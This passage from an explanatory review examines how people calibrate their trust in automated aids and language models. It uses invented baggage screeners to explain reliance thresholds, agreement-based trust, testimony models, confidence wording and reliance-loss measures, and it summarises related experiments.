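In both rows, her expectations have a correlation of 1 with the aids' reliability (before rounding). Overrating herself makes her underestimate the aids, and she underestimates the better ones more. It also makes her less sensitive to differences in reliability, so a 30-point difference changes her expectation by only about 20 points. But she still ranks the aids correctly, provided that she is equally accurate whichever aid she works with.

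Shared errors can distort this estimate. If the screener and Aid 3 are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they will both be wrong on 4% of bags. If they often err on the same bags, and are both wrong on 10%, they will agree on 80%, and the formula will put Aid 3's reliability at 100%. Aid 4, whose errors are independent of hers, agrees with her on only 74% of bags, and the formula correctly puts its reliability at 90%. She will therefore prefer Aid 3, even though Aid 4 is more reliable and catches more of what she misses. Shared errors are likely if developers trained the aid on screeners' past decisions. Agreement can also mislead when weapons are rare, because a screener and an aid that both cleared every bag would always agree and would both miss every weapon.

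### People rely more on a model that agrees with them

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people use agreement in this way. In their first experiment, 301 people read about speed dates and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They answered, saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer, but never learned the outcome. For the first 20 dates, people in a pilot study had been confident in their answers and had mostly agreed with each other. The model gave that popular answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these dates, depending on the participant's group. All three versions of the model were right on 70% of the dates, so how often the model agreed with a participant did not indicate how accurate it was.

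Participants nevertheless thought the model was more accurate, competent and reliable when it agreed with them more often. Everyone saw the same model predictions for ten further dates, about which people tended to feel unsure. The high-agreement group's final answers matched the model's more often than the low-agreement group's did, by 0.34 standard deviations. When their first answer differed from the model's, they also switched to the model's answer more often, by 0.49 standard deviations. These small to medium effects appeared whether the model was right or wrong.

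In the second experiment, the 466 participants also learned, after the first 20 dates, that the model had been right on 50% or 80% of them. This figure affected how much they relied on the model afterwards (by 0.39 and 0.32 standard deviations on the two measures). Their earlier rate of agreement with the model, now set at 50% or 80%, had no clear effect overall. Among people who learned that the model was 80% accurate, those who had agreed with it more seemed to switch to its answers slightly less, though the difference could be due to chance.

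Lu and Yin suggest that participants drew conclusions about themselves. They might have done so because the formula is symmetrical, so someone who knows the model's accuracy can use the formula to work out her own. If she agreed half the time with a model that was right 80% of the time, she could infer that she was right only half the time and should follow the model. If she agreed with it 80% of the time, she could infer that she was always right. Both inferences would be wrong here, because everyone judged the same dates and the popular answer was right on 70% of them.

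A third experiment varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model about a date. Among those who had mostly agreed with it when they felt sure, disagreeing when sure lowered reliance more than disagreeing when unsure. Among those who had mostly agreed with it when they felt unsure, the kind of disagreement made no detectable difference. Lu and Yin worry that people who doubt their own judgment may therefore ignore a clear warning. This result is less secure than the others because the groups unintentionally differed in how often they agreed with the model, and correcting for this meant excluding about a quarter of the 402 participants from the analysis.

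Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found much weaker effects. Their 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. On ten hard cases, the program chose between two models so that the recommendation matched the participant's own answer nine times, five times or once. More matches hardly changed how much people relied on the recommendations later. Reliance showed signs of increasing between one match and five, but only among people who received no outcome feedback, and nine matches did not increase it more than five did.

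One possible reason is that participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases. Under the agreement formula, one can infer almost nothing about *r* from agreement when *a* is close to 50%. Lu and Yin's participants felt sure of their answers and had more reason, though not always good reason, to treat them as a standard. Among Fogliato and colleagues' participants who got no feedback, however, those with five matches were more confident in their own predictions than those with one, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. They had read that the algorithm was well calibrated, so they may have taken its agreement as a sign that they were doing well, even though the program was arranging the agreement.

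People's impressions of a system's accuracy can also change while its accuracy stays the same. In an experiment reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), participants checked a system that detected objects in images. Its accuracy was constant, but all groups came to see it as less accurate over time. People who corrected the boxes it drew thought it less accurate than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. When the system identified the topics of texts, which leaves more room for opinion, perceived accuracy rose over time, although actual accuracy was again constant.

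### Olsson's model of belief and trust

Counting agreements ignores how sure the screener was of each answer. Philosophers who study testimony (what we learn from other people's word) have built models that use this information. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the two best-known ones. Both start from the idea that if a source makes a claim you think unlikely, you should believe the claim a little more and slightly lower your estimate of the source's reliability, which is what "trust" means in this literature. For example, if someone tells you that the Earth is flat, your trust in them will fall much more than your belief in a flat Earth will rise.

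In the model that Erik Olsson published in 2011, a person has a belief, which is the probability *p* that some claim is true, and a distribution over the source's possible reliabilities, with mean *t*. Suppose the screener is 90% sure that a bag is harmless, and her distribution for the aid's reliability is Beta(2, 1), which has a mean of 0.67. The aid raises an alarm. Her new belief that the bag is harmless is:

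*p*(1 − *t*)/(*p*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*)*t*) = 0.300/(0.300 + 0.067) = 0.82

To update her estimate of the aid, she considers what she would think if she opened the bag. If it were harmless, the aid would have one more failure, and the distribution would become Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.50. If it contained a weapon, the distribution would become Beta(3, 1), with a mean of 0.75. Since she can't open it, she weights these two means by her new belief:

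0.82 × 0.50 + 0.18 × 0.75 = 0.55

A person who was certain about the bag would update her estimate of the aid's reliability exactly as if she had outcome feedback. The less certain she is, the less she learns about the aid from one verdict, and at *p* = 0.5 she learns nothing.

Trouble starts when the source reports on the same claim more than once. Suppose the aid scans this bag from three angles and raises an alarm each time. Olsson's model, as researchers usually apply it, takes the results of each update as the starting point for the next. A full calculation considers all the alarms together. (Both assume that errors at different angles are independent once the aid's reliability is given.)

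| Alarms so far | Step by step: bag is harmless | Step by step: aid's reliability | Full calculation: bag is harmless | Full calculation: aid's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

In the step-by-step version, the screener thinks after two alarms that the aid is wrong more often than right, so the third alarm makes her *more* confident that the bag is harmless. The full calculation avoids this because, unlike the step-by-step version, it takes into account that the alarms are either all correct or all false, depending on whether the bag is harmless.

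Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither version is satisfactory. The step-by-step version gives evidence the wrong weight and makes the result depend on the order of the reports. The full calculation requires remembering every report, and they object that it evaluates the claim using only the initial view of the source, so that learning about the source plays no real part. That objection seems too strong, because someone who kept the aid's reliability fixed at 67% would be down to 0.53 after three alarms, compared with 0.69 in the full calculation. Growing doubt about the aid therefore does affect what she concludes about the bag.

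The rival model, which Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003, allows only two kinds of source. A reliable source is always right, and an unreliable one answers at random, typically with the odds of a coin toss. If the screener thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the aid is reliable, she expects it to be right 67% of the time, and the first alarm changes her beliefs exactly as in Olsson's model. Unlike Olsson's, this model doesn't allow a source to be worse than chance, so an alarm never counts as evidence of safety. But a single contradiction, such as one alarm and one all-clear for the same bag, proves that the source answers at random. This makes the model a poor description of an aid that is right 90% of the time, which Olsson's model can easily represent.

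### Does updating trust this way help?

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) simulated people who received ten reports about one claim from a source whose reliability varied from 0% to 100% across simulations. One simulated person used Olsson's model to update both their belief in the claim and their estimate of the source's reliability. Another assumed throughout that the source was right about two-thirds of the time. The study measured the squared error of each person's final belief.

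When both simulated people started undecided about the claim, they did about equally well. With highly reliable sources, the one who updated did slightly worse. Neither could cope with a source that was usually wrong, even though Olsson's model can represent one. Merdes and colleagues found almost the same errors when they ran a step-by-step version of Bovens and Hartmann's model.

A person who starts undecided can only judge whether the source is consistent. The first report moves her belief towards whatever the source claims, and later reports raise her trust in the source if they match that belief and lower it if they don't. A source that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 10% of the time are equally consistent, so on average she trusts them equally. Across the full range of reliability, from 0% to 100%, her estimates would not track reliability at all. If she can assume that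 sources do better than chance, consistency becomes a useful guide.

Prior knowledge also improved estimates of a source's reliability, but it improved beliefs about the claims less. In some simulations the person knew how often claims of this kind were true, and her estimates came much closer to the source's real reliability, especially when such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false. With very reliable sources, though, her beliefs about the claims were sometimes less accurate than without this knowledge, because she trusted her expectations so much that she almost ignored the reports.

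The main defence of belief-based updating is that there may be no better option. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) gives the example of a trial witness who testifies once about an event that nobody can replay. The court has no record of how often this witness has been right, so it can either assume some typical reliability or consider how plausible the testimony is. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) adds that outcome feedback also requires an assumption, because someone has to accept the "outcome" as true. For example, a screener who opens a bag and finds nothing may have overlooked a hidden compartment.

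This defence is strongest when people know a lot about the claims. A screener who is 99% sure what is in an obvious bag can learn almost as much about the aid from its verdict as if she had opened the bag. But she learns only how reliable the aid is on obvious bags, and she needs its help with the others.

The method can also polarize groups. In the 2024 simulations, groups of simulated people received evidence about a claim, and some also talked to one another. Among those who didn't talk, belief-based updating left some groups with members who were almost certain that the claim was true and others who were almost certain that it was false. This never happened with fixed trust. Communication made such polarization more common, and among people who updated their trust, larger networks made it worse. Everyone in the simulation aimed only to be accurate, but they disagreed because they discounted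 sources that contradicted their existing beliefs.

People seem to judge a source's reliability partly by what it claims. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 131 people to rate a person's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading a claim by that person. In one example, a nurse recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking Valium for a severe cough. On average, expected claims raised the ratings by 0.45 points and unexpected ones lowered them by 1.12. A replication with 79 other people confirmed the rise but did not clearly confirm the fall. In parallel experiments, people believed a claim *less* after hearing it from a source with little credibility, which fits Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's. These sources were all human, and people may respond differently to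 a machine's surprising output.

### Cues from the system itself

People who know too little to judge an answer can rely on the information that accompanies it. A stated accuracy is the most direct cue, and Lu and Yin's second experiment suggests that people give it more weight than how often the system has agreed with them. It can correct people's tendency to overrate a system that agrees with them and underrate one whose strengths differ from theirs, as long as the stated accuracy applies to their own cases. Language models' answers also contain less direct cues, such as confident wording and long explanations.

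*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people read these cues. Across several experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Most of them lacked the expertise to judge the multiple-choice answers themselves. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants did not see this measure. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, date from 2022 to 2024 and are now several generations old.

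People's estimates were further from the models' actual accuracy than the models' internal confidence was. Steyvers and colleagues call this the *calibration gap*. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Part of this may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers included a larger share of questions on which the models were unsure than the full test has. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the chosen questions and PaLM 2 on 50%. A participant whose estimates were accurate for a more ordinary mix of questions would have looked overconfident.

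The *discrimination gap* is harder to explain by the choice of questions. Discrimination here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, so assigning confidence at random would score 0.5.

| | Model's internal confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
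| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence scores contained a good deal of information about which answers were right, but people who read the explanations got little of it.

In further experiments, the researchers instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to vary the length of their explanations. People gave much higher estimates when the wording was more confident. They also gave higher estimates when explanations were longer, although long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only the answer and the model's stated confidence.

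The researchers then reanalyzed these data, keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed, so people can use verbal cues that reflect the model's confidence. Because the researchers selected from existing answers, this result doesn't show how people would respond to a model that always worded its answers this way. Participants also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and these were no more accurate in the selected cases, since people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one.

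Recent work mostly supports the finding that explanations persuade people more than they inform them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), written explanations together with the data behind them raised average confidence in wrong predictions from 3.46 to 3.90 but did not significantly improve accuracy.

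*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people were worse at spotting wrong answers when given the types of explanation they found more helpful. They rated explanations the model wrote after answering as most helpful, and the reasoning it produced while working out the answer as least helpful. When people found these explanations unhelpful, they tended to distrust the answer, and most of those answers were wrong. By contrast, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that the type of explanation did not affect people's confidence in their decisions, though they were more confident when the AI's certainty was high.

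Whether users can judge an answer's reliability from its wording depends on the model. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) compared how confidently models phrased their answers with how often they were right. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, but about 15% of its strongly worded answers were still wrong. The Llama 3.1 models were roughly as accurate however they phrased their answers, so their wording gave users no useful information about accuracy.

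Numerical confidence has similar problems. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. The gap widened on harder questions because confidence fell more slowly than accuracy. A user who relied on these figures would overestimate the models' accuracy by 9 percentage points on average and by more on hard questions, where an accurate warning would be most useful.

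Stated confidence may also be a poor basis for choosing between models. Of the models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score for its stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* treats this score as a measure of calibration, although the score also depends on how well a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Someone who wants the most accurate model would therefore choose a different one from someone who wants the most informative stated confidence.

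## Whether better-calibrated expectations lead to better use

Suppose a baggage screener judges 65% of bags correctly when she works alone. If she can't tell which of an aid's verdicts are wrong, and only wants to be right as often as possible, she should follow any aid that is right more than 65% of the time and ignore other aids. Her own accuracy is her *reliance threshold*. Her estimate of an aid's accuracy affects this decision only by being above or below that threshold.

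The four invented aids are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, so she should ignore Aid 1 and follow the others. If each aid checks the same number of bags, her accuracy will be:

(65% + 70% + 80% + 90%)/4 = 76.25%

Suppose all four invented screeners are right 65% of the time when working alone. Ana gets the best possible result under these assumptions because her expectations are exact. Cleo ranks the aids perfectly but underestimates each one's accuracy by 20 percentage points, so she follows only Aid 4 and is right 71.25% of the time. Dev's expectations are calibrated but only weakly related to the aids' actual reliability. He expects at least 70% accuracy from every aid, so he follows all four and is right 75% of the time. Ben expects 75% from each aid, so he also follows all four and gets the same result as Dev.

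An error in a screener's expectation lowers accuracy only if it puts the expectation on the wrong side of the threshold. The loss is then the gap between the aid's reliability and the screener's own accuracy. Cleo's expectations are off by 20 points for every aid, but she loses accuracy only by ignoring Aid 2 (5 points) and Aid 3 (15 points). Dev's only harmful error is following Aid 1, which lowers his accuracy on that aid by 5 points.

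Cleo does better when the decision is which aid to buy.

| | Accuracy when deciding whether to follow each aid | Accuracy after choosing one aid of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 76.25% | 90% |
| Ben | 75% | 75% on average |
| Cleo | 71.25% | 90% |
| Dev | 75% | 80% on average |

Ben has to pick at random, and Dev can't choose between Aids 2 and 4. Cleo picks Aid 4 and uses it because she expects 70% from it. People need to rank systems correctly to choose between them, but they also need roughly accurate expectations of how well a system performs to decide whether to use it at all.

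The threshold also depends on what the screener values. If she would give up 10 points of accuracy to save the time of checking a bag herself, the threshold drops to 55% and she should follow all four aids. If she considers a missed weapon much worse than a false alarm, she needs separate thresholds for following the aid when it raises an alarm and when it doesn't.

Ana can also do worse by misjudging her own accuracy. If she thought she was right 85% of the time, she would follow only Aid 4 and do no better than Cleo.

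### How people do in practice

The threshold rule is crude, but people often do worse than they would by following it. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) calls it the "best decides" model and compares it with six other ways of combining a person's judgment with an aid's. If a screener is right 65% of the time, the aid is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and neither is biased towards one answer, four of the seven methods could give the following results.

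| What the screener does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weighs the strength of the aid's evidence and her own ideally | 91% |
| Always follows the aid | 90% |
| Follows the aid on a random 90% of bags | 87.5% |
| Tosses a coin whenever they disagree | 77.5% |

The aid is so much better than she is that she gets nearly all the benefit here by following it. Even ideally weighing its advice against her own judgment adds only 1 point.

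In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, people judged whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their ability to tell the images apart came closest to the predictions of the two least efficient models, and it was about the same whether the aid gave only a verdict or also showed how strong its evidence was. These results describe what people did, so they could reflect expectations that were too low or accurate expectations that people didn't act on. Still, another experiment by Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's performance.

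Prompts can change how people rely on a system without clearly improving their results. Okamura and Yamada's *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) used a drone that inspected roads for potholes. Participants who received no prompts kept relying on the drone in a storm, when it was less accurate than they were. Those who received a verbal prompt were significantly better at telling potholes from sound road during the storm. All the prompted groups had higher overall accuracy, but the differences were not statistically significant.

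### Well-calibrated users were hardly more effective

In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (2015), Merritt, Lee and colleagues directly examined the link between calibration and performance. Their aid's reliability varied between 80% and 95% from one block of trials to the next. They measured calibration in three ways, including trust sensitivity, the correlation between a person's trust and the aid's reliability. People who were aware of the trend in the aid's reliability were better calibrated, but calibration was only weakly related to how well people did the task and how well they detected the aid's errors.

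This result is disappointing for anyone who thinks calibrated trust leads to good use, but the threshold may explain it. If an aid is 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% accurate for a quarter of a session each, people who are right 65% of the time alone should follow it throughout. Someone who expects 70% accuracy for the whole session will do exactly as well as someone who tracks every change, because both always expect the aid to be right more than 65% of the time and so have reason to follow it.

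The benefit is small even if the threshold lies within the aid's range. People who are right 85% of the time alone should work by hand while the aid is at 80%, but doing so raises their accuracy only from 87.5% to 88.75%. Over 200 verdicts, chance typically moves a person's score by about 2.3 points in either direction. If half the participants made this adjustment perfectly and the other half always followed the aid, the correlation between adjusting and final score would be about 0.27. Differences in participants' skill would lower it further.

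Noise in the measures of calibration would also weaken the observed correlation. If only half the variance in people's calibration scores came from real differences between them, the correlation would fall from 0.27 to 0.19, and calibration would account for less than 4% of the variation in performance. A correlation calculated for one person over a few blocks is likely to be at least that noisy. The narrow range of reliability makes this worse, since Lucas and colleagues note that users are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability than to small ones.

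None of this proves that calibration helps. A fairer test would include some aids that are much more accurate than the people using them and some that are much less accurate, because expectations could then make a large difference to the outcome. Some evidence from other settings suggests that calibration matters. In a controlled experiment, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, found that AI improved performance more for people of low ability, but that among people of equal ability, it helped more when their beliefs were well calibrated.

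The link with error detection is probably weak for a different reason. Someone could know an aid's reliability in every block and still not know which of its verdicts were wrong.

### Knowing which verdict is wrong

Ana knows that Aid 4 is wrong about 100 bags in every 1,000, but not which ones. If she picks 100 bags at random to judge for herself, she can expect the aid to be wrong about only 10 or so of them, and she will replace about 90 correct verdicts with her own less accurate ones. To catch errors efficiently, she needs discrimination, the ability to tell the aid's correct outputs from its wrong ones case by case.

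Discrimination lets a screener apply the threshold to each kind of bag separately. The aid from the earlier example is right on 95% of clear images, 60% of cluttered ones, and 88% overall. A screener who is right 65% of the time on both kinds should follow the aid on clear images and judge cluttered ones herself. This gives her an accuracy of 89%, compared with 88% if she always followed the aid. The gain is small because she is only slightly better than the aid on cluttered images. If she were right on 85% of them, her accuracy would be 93%.

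Information about the whole system doesn't necessarily help people use it better. Knocton and colleagues told some participants how many false alarms to expect from mine-detection software, but this didn't significantly improve their ability to find mines. The kind of figure people are given may matter. In Yang (2019), people who learned an aid's predictive values (how often it is right when it raises an alarm and when it doesn't) or its overall success rate relied on it more appropriately and scored higher than people who learned its hit rate and correct-rejection rate.

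A hit rate is the share of weapons that set off an alarm, but a screener facing an alarm wants to know the share of alarms that are real. At the hypothetical checkpoint where one bag in 1,000 holds a weapon, the hit rate was 80%, and 1.6% of alarms were real. Predictive values also give separate figures for alarms and silences, which is a small step towards judging single cases. The overall success rate doesn't separate them, but it helped too, so part of the benefit may have come from giving people figures they could use without further calculation.

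Describing a system's weaknesses might help more, if users can recognize the cases where they apply. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to evaluate an AI model's predictions about photographs of skin lesions. Each person saw 15 predictions, each with a melanoma score, a dependability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. Before starting, one group saw no examples, and three others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. A fifth group saw both kinds and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's output.

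Only this warning reliably affected how closely participants' ratings of individual predictions matched the model's performance. Their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but the researchers did not tell them the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. The set of 15 predictions each participant saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did.

Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with figures such as the model's accuracy over a whole set of cases. Someone who gave every prediction the same well-chosen rating could therefore appear calibrated without being able to identify any wrong ones. The participants also only rated the predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warning would have led them to use the model better.

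### Separating two kinds of loss

Researchers often define appropriate reliance as accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition can lead to contradictions. When people using AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet in several such experiments, most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong advice, which the definition counts as relying too much.

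Their alternative uses only the cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's. The *reliance level* is the share of these cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer. The standard is an ideal user who sees the same information and knows how often the AI and the person are right given that information.

Suppose a screener and an aid disagree on 100 bags, and one of them must be right about each bag. The aid is right on 45 of the 50 clear images and 15 of the 50 cluttered ones.

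| | Clear images on which she follows the aid | Cluttered images on which she follows the aid | Bags judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Best possible use | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| Best possible use at a reliance level of 60% | 50 | 10 | 76 |
| What this screener does | 40 | 20 | 64 |

The first row is the baseline, the best result available to someone who has to choose once between the aid and her own judgment. An ideal user could improve on it by 20 bags, and the framework divides the screener's shortfall by this number:

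- reliance loss = (80 − 76)/20 = 20%
- discrimination loss = (76 − 64)/20 = 60%

*Reliance loss* is what a screener loses by following the aid on 60 bags instead of 50, even if she chose those 60 as well as possible. *Discrimination loss* is what she loses by choosing the wrong bags to follow it on. If she followed the aid on a random half of each kind of image, she would have the right reliance level and no reliance loss, but she would judge only 50 bags correctly, 10 fewer than if she had always followed the aid.

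Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyse three well-known experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations of the AI's answers did not improve results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on it more than an ideal user would, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the gap between them and an ideal user came from poor discrimination, so teaching them the AI's overall accuracy more precisely would not have closed most of it.

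In Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little by overruling it. Participants did worse than the AI alone. Those who were told its accuracy had less discrimination loss than those who were shown which words had influenced it. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people distinguish between cases, which is puzzling because the figure was the same for every review. Part of the explanation may be that someone who always follows the AI makes no choices between cases and so has no discrimination loss, and the loss tends to shrink as people follow the AI more often.

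The third experiment, in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, suggests that a remedy can reduce one loss while increasing the other. Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had less reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start, but slightly more discrimination loss.

The estimates of discrimination loss are probably too high. In the main analysis, the ideal user knows the results of the experiment, so telling cases apart looks easier than it is. Guo and colleagues made a more cautious estimate, in which the ideal user can only distinguish groups of similar cases, and it supported the same conclusions. The framework also requires researchers to specify what each outcome is worth, which Benk and Sokol doubt is possible for many real decisions.

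### Confidence scores for single answers

If users can't tell which of a system's answers are wrong, labels showing its confidence in each answer might help. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how much such labels help and how much misleading ones harm. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants chose an answer, saw a supposed AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the puzzles.

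On 8 puzzles the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, which Fregosi and colleagues call calibrated. On these, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the AI's answer. On 7 others the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. (The remaining 5 had medium confidence.)

In statistical terms, the puzzles labelled calibrated differ from the others in discrimination, not calibration. High confidence always meant a right answer in the calibrated set and a wrong answer in the other. The experiment therefore compares a perfect signal with a reversed one, and an ordinary confidence score would fall between them.

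Participants seem to have taken the labels at face value. Fregosi and colleagues calculated an index of people's tendency to keep a wrong answer when the AI offered the right one. A value above 1 means they kept it more often than they changed it. The index was 0.54 when the AI was right with high confidence and 6.29 when it was right with low confidence. The researchers suggest that participants may have sensed the mismatch between confidence and correctness, partly because they rated the AI's help as slightly more useful on the calibrated puzzles (2.21 against 2.09 out of 4). But people would make the same pattern of decisions if they simply followed high-confidence answers and ignored low-confidence ones.

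The contrast might be smaller or larger with other puzzles, since each condition used different puzzles and everyone saw them in the same order. Misleading confidence might also do more harm to more capable people. Participants in a pilot study were right only about 26% of the time, so they had few correct answers to lose.

A confidence score doesn't need to be calibrated to be useful. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI appear more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. This is compatible with their own result if the exaggerated scores still separate right answers from wrong ones. Someone who gives advice too little weight might wrongly reject an answer stated with 80% confidence but accept it at 95%. The exaggeration corrects for that person's bias, though it would mislead anyone who took the figure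 literally.

The benefit of real confidence scores depends on how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues reviewed studies of factual questions and found discrimination scores mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. One of the studies reported an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. These studies used older models, but Rabanser and colleagues tested recent models that were better calibrated and found them no better at predicting their own failures on GAIA.

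With scores in this range, a user who wants few errors has to check many answers. The simulated model that had to discard 52% of its right answers to reduce its errors to 5% has a discrimination of 0.71. If the user checked the low-confidence answers by hand instead of discarding them, she would have to check about 600 of every 1,000 answers, most of them right. With a discrimination of 0.85, the model would still have to discard about 28% of its right answers, and she would have to check more than 400. According to Yona and colleagues, the share of right answers lost falls below 5% only when discrimination reaches about 0.95, well above anything they found for questions that depend on factual knowledge.

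They propose that models should instead word each answer to reflect their confidence in it, so that users still get uncertain answers but can see that they are uncertain. The gap that Steyvers and colleagues found between models' internal confidence and people's estimates suggests that this could help. But the wording can only convey the confidence the model has, so if a model is consistently confident of a wrong answer, it will present that answer as confidently as a right one.
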